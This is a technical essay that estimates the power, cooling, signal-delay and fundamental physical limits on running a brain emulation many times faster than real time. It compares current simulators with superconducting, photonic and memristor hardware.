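The microcircuit's firing rate of 3.2 spikes per second per neuron is probably too high. Sandberg's review *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) reports that an average above 3.1 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At AI Impacts' estimate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the machine would need 0.2 to 3.9 megawatts if its energy use fell in proportion to the number of spikes. In practice it would fall by less, because the machine also uses energy to update silent neurons, and its transistors leak current while cores wait for each other.

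The 13 nanojoules cover only the processors, not the host computer, power supplies or cooling. The neuroAIx cluster's figure of 47.55 nanojoules includes external memory and everything else on its boards, and would bring the human total to 23 megawatts. Neither figure includes the energy needed to carry spikes between distant parts of a brain-sized machine, since the microcircuit is only one small patch.

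Simulating neurons in more detail could raise the total much further. Sandberg quotes an estimate by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that one compartment with explicit ion channels takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. If every synapse needed such a compartment, the 150 trillion synapses would need 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second in real time. By Sandberg's figures, a 2015 graphics processor used 0.04 nanojoules per operation at its peak rate, so the emulation would draw about 7 gigawatts. Newer chips would need less power, but they would also fall short of their peak rates.

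Estimates that start from an assumed number of operations vary even more. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over a million times the figure calculated here. Sandberg calculated that at 25 nanojoules per operation, his average for the world's computers at the time, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most published estimates of the brain's capacity. The median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected, 10¹⁸ operations per second, would need 40 megawatts on the 2015 graphics processor. Sandberg remarked that assuming an operation count and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". Starting from a measured energy per event avoids part of this problem, but the measurement applies only to a model with very simple neurons.

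### The brain's 20 watts

A brain that uses 20 watts for 480 trillion synaptic events per second uses 42 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule) per event. This is within the range of 19 to 760 femtojoules that Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) quote for biology in *Constructive community race*, their review of microcircuit simulations. The Graphcore processors use about 300,000 times as much energy per event as the brain.

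Sandberg reproduces a calculation by Karlheinz Meier, a physicist who led work on BrainScaleS, that divides the brain's 20 watts into about 10 watts for spikes and 10 watts for synaptic transmission. In more detailed measurements, spikes account for 13% of the brain's energy use, and maintaining resting voltages in neurons and glial cells accounts for 38%. A living brain, like a computer, therefore uses a lot of energy just to stay ready. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites an estimate that about 95% of neural energy goes to communication and only the rest to anything like arithmetic.

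Communication probably dominates the machine's energy use too. A synaptic event essentially requires one addition, but the 13 nanojoules it uses would be enough for about 330 operations on the 2015 graphics processor running at its peak. The rest of the energy is used in finding the synapse, moving the data, updating neurons and waiting. A purpose-built chip might avoid much of this. If each event took only 0.04 nanojoules, emulating a human brain would require 19 kilowatts in real time and 19 megawatts at S = 1,000.

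Progress towards that figure depends mostly on moving data with less energy, and data movement has improved more slowly than arithmetic. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak arithmetic rate of hardware has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold over the same interval. These are trends in speed, not energy, but they suggest that a brain simulation will gain less from new chips than their advertised performance implies.

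### Whether faster machines use more energy per event

Scaling power in proportion to speed assumes that the energy per event stays constant. Results on the microcircuit benchmark seem to contradict this assumption. Senk and colleagues found that between 2018 and 2023 simulations became about a hundred times faster while their energy per event fell about a hundredfold. They explain that a machine drawing constant power uses half the energy if it finishes in half the time. From their figures, the server cluster that reached S = 0.4 in 2018 drew about 3,900 watts, and the neuroAIx cluster that reached S = 20 in 2023 drew about 900.

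This trend compares different machines, most of them with newer chips than the ones before, so it doesn't mean that an engineer can speed up one design without using more power. Extending the trend for reprogrammable chips to S = 100, Senk and colleagues project about 10 nanojoules per event, or 480 megawatts for a human brain. BrainScaleS-1 already uses about 12 nanojoules per event at S = 10,000, for its reduced version of the microcircuit. At that energy and speed, a human-scale network would draw 58 gigawatts. Analog circuits draw much of their current whether or not spikes arrive, so running them more slowly would raise the energy per event.

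Running a digital chip at a faster clock rate usually requires a higher supply voltage, and the energy of each operation grows with the square of that voltage. If a 20% faster clock requires a 20% higher voltage, each operation takes 44% more energy and the chip draws 73% more power. Lowering the voltage and clock rate saves energy until operations take so long that the extra energy lost to leakage outweighs the saving.

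Adding processors avoids the higher voltage but can also increase energy use. By Senk and colleagues' figures, the second server in the 2022 NEST runs made the microcircuit 26% faster but raised the energy per event by 45%, because both servers drew power while they waited for each other. Better software can increase speed while reducing energy use. The reorganized software that made SpiNNaker 20 times faster also cut its energy per event to about a seventh, since its cores wasted less time.

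### The conflict between a small machine and a cool one

Suppose the emulation runs in a cube with sides of length L. A spike might have to cross the whole cube within the minimum synaptic delay, d, which lasts d/S seconds of real time. If signals travel at speed v,

L ≤ v d / S

The heat has to get out as well. If the machine draws power P in real time, it draws S × P at speed S. A cube has six faces of area L², and each square metre can give off at most q watts, so

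S × P ≤ 6 q L²

Substituting the largest L that the delay allows gives

S³ ≤ 6 q (v d)² / P

Doubling the speed-up S doubles the heat the machine produces and halves its maximum length, which cuts its surface area to a quarter. Each square centimetre of surface then has to shed eight times as much heat.

If the emulation draws 6.3 megawatts in real time, the minimum delay is 0.1 milliseconds, signals travel at 200,000 kilometres per second and the heat flux is 100 watts per square centimetre, the limit on S is about 700. The machine would be 28 metres on each side and draw 4.6 gigawatts. It would need about 64 million Graphcore processors working as they did in the record run, spaced roughly seven centimetres apart in each direction. An emulation with a compartment for every synapse would draw 7 gigawatts in real time, which lowers the limit to about S = 70.

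A machine as efficient as the brain would have a limit of about S = 50,000 and a side of 0.4 metres. This limit is only about 70 times higher, although the machine uses 300,000 times less energy, because S depends on the cube root of the power. Using a tenth of the energy, or cooling ten times better, raises S by a factor of 2.2.

At a millionfold speedup, the cube could be at most 2 centimetres across, and its surface could give off at most 2.4 kilowatts. The emulation would therefore have to use no more than 2.4 milliwatts when running at real-time speed, about 1/8,000 of the power a living brain uses. Each synaptic event could use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, some 1,700 times the theoretical minimum for erasing a single bit at room temperature.

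### What cooling systems can remove

The assumed 100 watts per square centimetre is close to what powerful AI chips give off. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts on a chip of about 8 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre, and small areas of a chip can give off several times the average. The Graphcore processors in the microcircuit run drew about 72 watts each, or roughly 9 watts per square centimetre. A BrainScaleS-1 wafer handling 162 billion synaptic events per second at 12 nanojoules each gives off about 6 watts per square centimetre. Heat therefore does not limit the speed of today's fastest microcircuit simulations.

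Laboratories have removed heat from surfaces at much higher rates. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford University cut microscopic water channels into a piece of silicon and removed 790 watts per square centimetre. In 2020 a team at the Swiss university EPFL built the channels into the same chip as the electronics and reported about 1,700 watts per square centimetre. If the whole surface of the cube could give off heat at that rate, S would rise from about 700 to 1,900, and the cube would shrink to 11 metres.

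Cooling one chip is easier than cooling a solid block of them, because the coolant from each chip has to get past all the others. Current data centres solve this by spreading the chips out. A liquid-cooled rack of 72 graphics processors of Nvidia's Blackwell generation draws roughly 130 kilowatts and takes up about 1.6 cubic metres, so it gives off about 80 kilowatts per cubic metre.

### Coolant flowing through the machine

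Racks have pipes running through them, so their heat doesn't have to reach the outside of the building before the coolant picks it up. If every cubic metre can give off h watts, the limit on heat is S × P ≤ h L³, and combining it with the delay gives

S⁴ ≤ h (v d)³ / P

At 80 kilowatts per cubic metre, S is about 560 and L is 35 metres. The cube would hold about 27,000 racks and draw 3.6 gigawatts. These figures are optimistic because the cube has no aisles and no space for the pipes and cables that serve the racks in the middle.

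Engineers could pack chips more tightly than that, but the coolant can absorb only a limited amount of heat as it passes through. In a stack with chips one millimetre apart, each giving off 100 watts per square centimetre, water might fill a quarter of the stack's thickness and flow at one metre per second. It would warm by 20 °C after travelling about 2 centimetres. A stack longer than that in the direction of flow would need faster water, wider channels or hotter chips.

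In a dense machine, the limit is therefore how much water can pass through one face of the cube. Water that warms by 20 °C carries off 84 million joules per cubic metre. If it fills a quarter of the cross-section and moves at one metre per second, it removes 21 megawatts for each square metre of the face. Calling this quantity w,

S³ ≤ w (v d)² / P

The limit again depends on the square of the cube's side, so the cube-root relation returns. This gives S ≈ 1,100 for a cube 18 metres across. More than 80 cubic metres of water would flow through the cube every second, as much as a medium-sized river carries, and every chip would have to be close enough to a water channel to be cooled.

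The brain uses the same method at a much smaller scale. Sandberg gives its blood flow as 750 to 1,000 millilitres per minute, so its 20 watts of heat warm the blood by 0.3 to 0.4 °C. He calls the cooling relatively tight because arterial blood is already at body temperature when it arrives. A biological brain that ran a hundred times faster on the same blood supply would heat the blood by more than 30 °C.

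### How longer delays loosen the limit

The formulas allow for a spike that must cross the entire machine within 0.1 milliseconds, but most delays are longer. In the model that Feng and colleagues ran on LineShine, they averaged about 7.6 milliseconds. If no delay between distant parts of the machine were shorter than that, the surface-cooled machine could reach S ≈ 13,000 and measure 117 metres across. S grows with the delay to the power of two thirds, so lengthening the delay raises S more than improving the cooling by the same factor.

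The average is too generous, because a brain also has fast connections over long distances. A machine that keeps the brain's layout gives a better estimate. At 60 metres per second, the top speed in white matter, a signal takes about 2.8 milliseconds to travel the 17-centimetre length of the brain. Using this delay for d raises the limit for the 6.3-megawatt emulation to about S = 6,700, in a cube 84 metres across.

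The table compares these cases. The delay is the biological time within which a signal may have to cross the whole machine.

| Power in real time | How the heat leaves | Delay | Highest S | Side of cube | Power at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 MW | Surface, 100 W/cm² | 0.1 ms | 700 | 28 m | 4.6 GW |
| 6.3 MW | Racks, 80 kW per m³ | 0.1 ms | 560 | 35 m | 3.6 GW |
| 6.3 MW | Water through a quarter of the cross-section | 0.1 ms | 1,100 | 18 m | 6.9 GW |
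| 6.3 MW | Surface, 100 W/cm² | 2.8 ms | 6,700 | 84 m | 42 GW |
| 19 kW (0.04 nJ per event) | Surface, 100 W/cm² | 0.1 ms | 5,000 | 4 m | 96 MW |
| 20 W | Surface, 100 W/cm² | 0.1 ms | 50,000 | 0.4 m | 1 MW |
| 20 W | Surface, 100 W/cm² | 2.8 ms | 460,000 | 1.2 m | 9 MW |

A machine with the brain's layout and today's energy use per event would run short of electricity before it ran out of room for cooling. Running a single mind at S = 6,700 would take the output of about forty large nuclear reactors. Message handling would probably limit the machine to a lower speed, since it caps S at 1,000 if it takes 100 nanoseconds.

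At a millionfold speedup, a machine that kept the brain's layout could be a cube up to 57 centimetres across, whose surface could shed 1.9 megawatts. The emulation could then use at most 1.9 watts when run in real time, about a tenth of what the brain uses. Colder electronics might help, but refrigeration also takes power. Without the brain's layout, the limit at the same speedup would be the 2.4 thousandths of a watt calculated earlier, so keeping neighbouring neurons together would allow 800 times as much energy per event.

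## Superconducting, photonic and other unconventional hardware

Much of the heat and delay in today's brain simulations comes from ordinary transistors and wires, so some engineers want to build neurons from other components. Superconducting circuits switch in picoseconds and use very little energy. Light can reach thousands of synapses at once. Memristors store a synapse's strength in the same component that computes with it. Developers of this hardware report speeds thousands to millions of times the brain's, but these are usually the speeds of single devices. Most of the networks they have built are tiny, so nobody has yet measured the speed of a large one.

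### Josephson junctions as neurons

A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a thin insulating barrier. Current crosses the barrier without a voltage until it reaches a critical current, and then a voltage appears. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) compares the junction to a pore in a neuron's membrane and the critical current to the neuron's threshold.

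In *Josephson junction simulation of neurons*, Crotty, Schult and Segall (2010) compare a Josephson junction to a pendulum, which obeys an equation of the same form. A weak steady push tilts the pendulum, and a strong one keeps it rotating. A push of the right size and duration sends it over the top once, and then it settles. In a junction, the equivalent of one turn produces a voltage pulse that lasts picoseconds and is nearly identical each time.

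One design for an artificial neuron is a superconducting loop with two junctions. A steady current holds the junctions just below their critical current. Extra input pushes the "pulse" junction past this limit, which sends out a spike and builds up magnetic flux in the loop. The flux then pushes the "control" junction past its limit, which drains the loop and resets the neuron. The pulse junction acts like a neuron's sodium channels, which raise its voltage, and the control junction acts like its potassium channels, which lower it. A synapse is a small resonant circuit that delays the pulse and spreads it out before passing it on.

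A spike takes about 50 picoseconds in this design and about a millisecond in the brain, a ratio of 20 million. Crotty and colleagues estimated that one chip could hold up to 10,000 neurons, because manufacturers had already made circuits with 20,000 junctions. That estimate leaves no junctions for distributing spikes, and their speed comparison assumes that connections add no time. But a Josephson circuit can drive only about ten others, according to *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (Shainline, 2018). A spike would have to pass through at least four stages of repeaters to reach the 3,880 synapses of an average microcircuit neuron.

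Distance is a stricter limit. At a speed-up of S = 20 million, a synaptic delay of 0.1 milliseconds lasts 5 picoseconds. Light travels only a millimetre through glass in that time, so a brain-sized network could not use the full speed of its junctions.

### Two neurons at 25 billion spikes per second

Segall, LeGro and colleagues (2016) built two Josephson junction neurons and connected them in a loop (*Synchronization dynamics on the picosecond timescale in coupled Josephson junction neurons*). Each neuron's axon was a chain of 20 junctions that carried its pulse to an adjustable synapse. At 4.2 kelvin, the neurons fired 25 to 50 billion times per second, either together or alternately, and changing the strength or delay of the synapses switched them between the two patterns.

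The pulses were too fast to record directly, so the team merged copies of both neurons' spikes on the chip and measured the frequency of the combined signal. This frequency matched the neurons' own when they fired together and was twice as high when they alternated. Mapping the firing patterns over a wide range of settings took 51 minutes. A digital simulation needed about 60 hours for a thousandth as many settings, so the circuit was more than 70,000 times faster per setting. This ratio compares the circuit with a digital simulation rather than with real time, so it is not a speed factor. The circuit could have done the mapping faster, but the measuring instruments limited the speed.

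Later work has done more to broaden the range of devices than to build larger circuits. *Inductively coupled Josephson junctions* (2025) lists neurons and synapses based on superconducting nanowires, other kinds of junction and combinations with optics, and notes that this work includes circuit simulations and theory as well as experiments. *Learning dynamics on the picosecond timescale in a superconducting synapse structure* (2025) concerns a single type of synapse. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review, describes a spiking network by Schneider and colleagues with switching energies of around an attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joules) and clock rates of tens of gigahertz, though a clock rate is only a device speed.

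### Memory and cooling

Superconducting circuits can store information as a current that circulates in a loop without using power, but the loops take up a lot of space. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (Shainline, Chiles and colleagues, 2018) describes designs in which a junction is about a micrometre across. A one-bit memory with two such junctions would cover at least 2 square micrometres, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for a memory cell in an advanced silicon chip. Superconducting memory therefore needs roughly a hundred times the area per bit, which is a serious drawback for a machine that has to store some 150 trillion synapses.

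Cooling also takes a lot of power. Shainline estimates that removing one watt of heat at 4.2 kelvin takes about 1,000 watts of refrigeration. The theoretical minimum is about 70 watts, and the largest helium plants use roughly 250, but small systems need much more. Shainline and colleagues calculated that a chip with 8,100 neurons would dissipate less than 10 milliwatts, while its cooler would draw a few hundred watts, tens of thousands of times as much.

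Josephson circuits use so little energy that they could be more efficient than the brain even with cooling included. Segall and colleagues' neurons used about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per spike, or 10 femtojoules if cooling multiplies the energy by a thousand. Each spike crossed one synapse, so the comparable figure for the brain is 42 femtojoules per synaptic event. A full network would also use energy for repeaters and memory, which the two-neuron circuit barely needed.

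### Superconducting neurons that signal with light

Jeffrey Shainline's group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed using superconducting circuits for computing and light for communication. An electrical wire carries signals more slowly the more places it connects to, so chips usually send spikes over shared lines, where they queue. Light does not slow down this way, and a pulse can reach as many synapses as it has photons.

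In a superconducting optoelectronic neuron, a photon arriving at a synapse strikes a superconducting detector, which adds a little current to a loop that sums the current from many synapses. When the total reaches a threshold, a junction emits a pulse, which a chain of amplifiers strengthens until it can drive a tiny light-emitting diode. Thin glass-like channels called waveguides carry the light to the next neurons. Shainline, McCaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons IV*, calculated that this amplifier chain would let a neuron fire at least 20 million times per second.

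*Circuit designs for superconducting optoelectronic loop neurons* (Shainline, 2018) describes a computing platform with thirty thousand times the speed of the brain. NIST has said that the technology may someday allow systems 100,000 times faster than the brain. Different biological baselines could explain the gap. The neurons' maximum firing rate of 20 million per second is 33,000 times the brain's fastest observed rhythms (600 cycles per second) and 100,000 times the peak rate Bostrom used (200 spikes per second). Both ratios leave out synaptic delay. At S = 33,000, a biological delay of 0.1 milliseconds shrinks to 3 nanoseconds, and the amplifiers, diode and detector would all have to respond within that time.

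The energy estimates are more encouraging. Shainline and colleagues assume ten photons per synapse and a total light-production efficiency of one in 10,000. At a wavelength of 1.5 micrometres, each synaptic event would then take 13 femtojoules, or 13 picojoules with cooling. The figure with cooling is a thousandth of what the Graphcore processors used for the microcircuit, but it covers only the light. Emulating a human brain would take about 6 kilowatts in real time and 190 megawatts at S = 30,000. At that speed, the machine would release 190 kilowatts of heat at 4 kelvin, more than the refrigerators of the Large Hadron Collider can remove at about that temperature.

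NIST demonstrated the single-photon synapses but had not yet combined them with light sources on the same chip to make complete neurons. Shainline has since founded a company, Great Sky, to develop the technology. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) reports that a Great Sky chip kept up with recorded fusion-reactor measurements arriving a million times per second, sorting anomalies and forecasting disruptions in the plasma. A brain simulation that took in one sample per 0.1-millisecond step at that rate would run at S = 100, but the test did not measure the chip's top speed or its behaviour as a model of brain tissue.

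In its announcement, Great Sky called the chip its largest to date but gave no neuron count. The company plans to show a network ten times larger in December, according to Business News This Week's *Great Sky’s High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas*, or in early 2027, according to ExecutiveGov. Jones (2026), in *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives*, reported that the company told Semafor its hardware can process video more than a million times faster than conventional models. That claim compares the hardware with other AI systems, so it has no bearing on S.

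### How many neurons light can connect

Shainline also calculated how large a brain can be before its parts lose touch with each other. Neuroscientists think that distant regions combine information through shared rhythms, and he assumed that a signal must cross the network within one cycle. At signal speed v and frequency f, the network can be v/f across. If the neurons lie in a sheet and each is w wide, the number that can take part is

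N = (v / (w f))²

For the human cortex, he used a signal speed of 2 metres per second, neurons 2.4 micrometres wide and a rhythm of 6 cycles per second. The formula gives 19 billion neurons, close to the actual 16 billion. However, the agreement is loose because the rhythm ranges from 4 to 8 cycles per second, which gives estimates from 43 billion down to 11 billion.

Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a network connected by light could sustain oscillations of a million cycles per second across a large data centre of about 100,000 square metres. Shainline and colleagues calculated that a building this size could hold 100 trillion neurons on wafers stacked 100 deep.

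Shainline used the formula to estimate how large a cognitive system could become, but it can also give a speed. Optoelectronic neurons are about 0.27 millimetres wide, so 16 billion of them would form a sheet 34 metres across. Light could cross that sheet nearly 9 million times per second, about 1.5 million times faster than the 6 Hz rhythm.

That figure is far too high for an emulation, for two reasons. The neurons in this design average only about 200 synapses each. At 200 million synapses per wafer, 150 trillion synapses would need 750,000 wafers, enough to cover a sheet 230 metres across. More importantly, the formula gives a signal a whole cycle, about 170 milliseconds of biological time, to cross the network, but the fastest white matter axons cross a brain in about 2.8 milliseconds. Light in glass takes 1.15 microseconds to travel 230 metres, so matching those axons limits S to about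 2,500.

Stacking the wafers would recover much of the speed. With one wafer per millimetre, they would fill a cube 3.8 metres on a side, and the limit would rise to about 150,000. Cooling the stack would be easier than cooling stacked silicon chips, because Shainline and colleagues expect the superconducting wafers to give off only about 10 watts per square metre, a hundred-thousandth of the heat flux of a powerful AI chip. Liquid helium could easily remove that much heat.

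### Photonic neurons and weight banks

Photonic designs use light for some or all of the computing, usually at room temperature. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) traces one influential design, "broadcast-and-weight", to 2014. Each neuron sends light at its own wavelength into a waveguide that many neurons share. Every receiving neuron has a row of microscopic rings called a weight bank. Each ring is tuned to one wavelength and passes on a fraction of its light, and that fraction is the strength of the synapse. A detector turns the combined light into a current, so adding up a hundred inputs takes no longer than adding up two. The current then drives the neuron's own laser.

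The band that most long-distance fibre links use is about 4.4 terahertz wide, which fits only about 90 wavelengths at a common spacing of 50 gigahertz. With one wavelength per input, a neuron with 3,880 inputs would need more than 40 waveguides, each with its own weight bank.

The rings are also large. If each takes up a square 20 micrometres wide, 150 trillion of them would cover 60,000 square metres. Their wavelengths drift with temperature, and a heater that holds a ring steady typically uses around a milliwatt, so the rings of a human-scale network would draw 150 gigawatts whether or not any neuron fired. Because this power doesn't increase with speed, the energy per synaptic event falls as the emulation runs faster, but it would reach the Graphcore figure only at S ≈ 24,000. Rings that keep their setting without heaters would avoid most of this power use. Shainline estimates that detecting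 light at room temperature may also take a thousand photons or more per pulse.

Light is also hard to store. A neuron has to retain its recent input for about 10 milliseconds of biological time, but compact optical cavities rarely hold light for longer than a nanosecond. A neuron that summed its input as stored light would have to run at about S = 10 million, too fast for signals to cross a brain-sized machine in time. Slower designs have to hold the running total as electric charge or current, as the NIST neurons do.

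Recent photonic chips do more of the computation optically. *Nonlinear Photonic Neuromorphic Chips for Spiking Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes hardware that does both the weighting and the threshold step optically, whereas most photonic chips do only the weighting that way. *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* (2025) describes a chip that spikes at gigahertz rates, about 5 million times a neuron's peak rate of 200 spikes per second. An all-optical chip that Johannes Feldmann and colleagues described in 2019 had four neurons and 60 synapses, and later chips still have far fewer neurons than the microcircuit's 77,169.

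### Memristors

A memristor is a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store a synapse's strength. Engineers arrange memristors in a grid called a crossbar. A voltage on each row drives a current through each memristor in that row in proportion to the memristor's conductance, and the currents add up along the columns. This multiplies every input by all the strengths in its row in one operation, without fetching the strengths from memory.

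In 2023 an IBM team used five such chips to run a speech-recognition network, not a model of brain tissue. The network had 45 million connection strengths, about 15% of the number of synapses in the microcircuit.

A chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reported in 2026, reconstructed the folded surface of the human cortex up to 478 times faster than an A100 graphics processor, for uses such as brain surgery (The Indian Express, *How Chinese researchers just mapped human brain 478 times faster*). It did not simulate any neurons firing. The chip measures 0.28 square millimetres and runs at 50 MHz, according to TRT Haber's *Bilim insanları beyin hızında çalışan çip geliştirdi*. A memristor machine that completed a 0.1-millisecond timestep in every cycle at that clock rate would reach S = 5,000, but only if spikes also travelled between its chips within the same 20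 nanoseconds.

Memristors are attractive for emulation mainly because they can be packed densely. If each takes up 0.1 square micrometres, 150 trillion of them, one per synapse, would fit on about 200 wafers. Real machines would need many more, because a crossbar has a memristor for every possible connection and a brain makes few of those connections. Even within the microcircuit, only about 5% of possible connections exist. If only 5% of the memristors were used, the synapses would need about 4,200 wafers.

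Learning would wear the memristors out. The Chinese chip uses phase-change memristors, which typically survive between a million and a billion rewrites. A synapse that changed with every spike it received would be rewritten about 100 million times per subjective year, which would last about nine hours at S = 1,000. The memristors' conductance also drifts after each write. The Chinese team used this drift in its calculation, but in an emulated person it would slowly alter memories unless the machine kept correcting it.

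### Wafers, stacks and brain-sized machines

Wafer-scale chips have the strongest evidence of network speed in this group. The BrainScaleS-1 wafer, made of ordinary silicon, ran 7,712 neurons at S = 10,000. Senk and colleagues describe the network connecting its 384 chips as circuit-switched, meaning that spikes travel along paths set up in advance and need no routing decisions.

Stacking has so far improved memory bandwidth more than simulation speed. In 2018 the V100 graphics processor, which has stacked memory beside its processing chip, reached only S = 0.55 on the microcircuit.

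The table compares the speed of each device with the largest network described above. The last two columns are based on 150 trillion synapses on 30-centimetre wafers, stacked one per millimetre in a cube. The highest S is the 2.8 milliseconds a fast axon takes to cross the brain divided by the time light in glass takes to cross that cube, ignoring all other delays.

| Hardware | Device speed relative to a neuron | Network shown | Wafers needed | Highest S from signal travel |
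|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josephson neurons | 20 million | 2 neurons | 150,000, with optical links for highly connected neurons | 260,000 |
| Superconducting optoelectronic neurons | 33,000 to 100,000 | Chip of unpublished size, not a brain model | 750,000 | 150,000 |
| Photonic neurons with weight banks | About 5 million | 4 neurons and 60 synapses in 2019; later chips also small | 850,000 | 140,000 |
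| Memristor crossbars | 5,000 at one timestep per 50 MHz cycle | 45 million connection strengths, not a brain model | 4,200 | 850,000 |

The Josephson row relies on Shainline and colleagues' estimate that a wafer could hold a billion synapses if neurons with up to 20 connections used electrical signals and the rest used light. The wafer counts leave out much of the supporting circuitry and all of the space for coolant, so real machines would be larger and their limits lower. Delays in handling each spike would lower the limits further, but nobody has measured these delays in a large network of any of these devices.

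## Fundamental physical limits on computation

Physics sets some limits on computers that better components cannot remove. Erasing information releases heat, fast changes require energy, a given volume can hold only a limited amount of information, and no signal travels faster than light. How much each limit restricts an emulated brain depends on how much computation the emulation requires. If it performs 10¹⁸ operations per simulated second, the top of Schons's range, and each operation uses the 5,000 logic gates of a 16-bit multiplier, the machine performs 5 × 10²¹ gate operations per simulated second.

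### The heat released by erasing information

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the laws of motion never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. If a circuit resets a bit to 0 whatever its value was, the old value must either be stored elsewhere in the computer or end up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Ordinary logic gates lose information constantly. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four inputs, so the output alone doesn't reveal which input it received.

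The table gives the minimum power for an emulated human brain at 300 kelvin under three assumptions about how much the machine erases.

| What the machine erases | Bits per simulated second | Real time | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit sum per synaptic event | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 44 microwatts | 44 milliwatts | 44 W |
| One 32-bit result per operation | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 92 milliwatts | 92 W | 92 kW |
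| One bit per gate operation | 5 × 10²¹ | 14 W | 14 kW | 14 MW |

The Graphcore processors would need 6.3 megawatts to handle the same synaptic events in real time, about 140 billion times the minimum in the first row. The processors also update neurons and move data, which the first row leaves out. The third row is closest to how ordinary chips work. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a book on molecular machines, estimates that conventional designs erase between 0.1 and 1 bit each time a gate operates.

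No working machine could reach these minimums, because they assume infinitely slow erasure. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) notes that any erasure completed in a limited time releases more heat. Reliability adds much more heat. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) explains that an energy barrier of height E holds each bit in its state, and that the chance of heat knocking the bit over the barrier is proportional to e^(−E/kT). If that expression is the chance of error per gate operation, a barrier of 60 kT would give about one error every six simulated hours. A machine that turned 60 kT into heat at every gate operation would use 87 times Landauer's minimum, or 1.2 kilowatts when running in real time.

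Conventional chips lose a signal's entire energy. A wire that represents a 1 holds electric charge, which the circuit discards when the bit changes to 0. According to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on low-energy circuit design, a circuit can recover the charge only if it first undoes the computation that put it there. Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts for roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 5,000 gates per operation, each gate operation uses about 49,000 times Landauer's minimum, even at the chip's peak rate.

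### How energy limits the rate of change

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that the energy a machine contains limits how fast it can compute, though the machine can keep and reuse that energy. In quantum mechanics, a system's state is a combination of components with definite energies, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The system becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state only when these oscillations have moved far enough out of step to cancel. If its average energy is E above the lowest possible, this takes at least h/(4E), where h is Planck's constant. A system that alternates between two states can change this fast, but one that passes through a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast, so a joule of energy allows at most 3 × 10³³ operations per second.

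At S = 1,000,000, the emulation performs 5 × 10²⁷ gate operations per second, so it needs to contain at least 1.7 microjoules of energy. This is very little energy, but the calculation assumes that the operations can share it in any way. The time limit on each gate is more demanding, because some gates have to operate in sequence. The chain of 15 arithmetic operations for one timestep takes about 120 clock cycles, which is 2,400 gates in sequence if a signal passes through 20 gates per cycle. Each gate then has 42 femtoseconds, and Margolus and Levitin's theorem requires it to use at least 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, slightly more than Landauer's minimum.

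Sandberg puts the shortest switching time for a computer made of molecules at about a femtosecond, because faster changes involve enough energy to break chemical bonds. A chain of 2,400 gates switching at that speed would allow an emulation to run about 42 million times faster than real time. With the 1.5-picosecond transistors that Hanson cites, the speedup would be about 28,000.

### Bremermann's limit and the ultimate laptop

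In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on computing speed based on a machine's mass. Dividing the energy equivalent of that mass by Planck's constant, h, gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time, among other errors. Bremermann's figure is still within a factor of about four of the 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second that Lloyd derived from the later theorem for a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". By Bremermann's figure, an emulation at S = 1,000,000 would need at least 3.7 × 10⁻²³ kilograms, about the mass of one small protein molecule.

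The number has little practical meaning, because nearly all the energy in ordinary matter is in the form of mass. To use all of it, Lloyd's laptop would have to become a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin. Even if only one operation in 10¹⁰ produced an error, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun.

Lloyd also estimated what a kilogram of ordinary matter could do. If most of its 10²⁵ atomic nuclei each stored a bit, and each bit changed 10¹⁵ times per second, the machine would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This total throughput is 2 × 10¹⁸ times the rate needed for real-time emulation, but one emulated brain could use only a tiny part of it because signals take time to cross the machine. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross a one-litre computer. If a spike might have to cross it within 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, the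 speedup S cannot exceed about 300,000.

### How much information fits in a machine

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region with limited size and energy can be in only a limited number of distinguishable states. Sandberg gives the resulting limit for a sphere of mass M and radius R:

information ≤ 2.6 × 10⁴³ × M × R bits

with M in kilograms and R in metres. A sphere with the mass and size of a brain could hold about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. At seven bytes per synapse, 150 trillion synapses take 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated less than 10¹⁵ in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. Bekenstein's bound therefore leaves room for at least 10²⁶ times as much information as an emulation needs.

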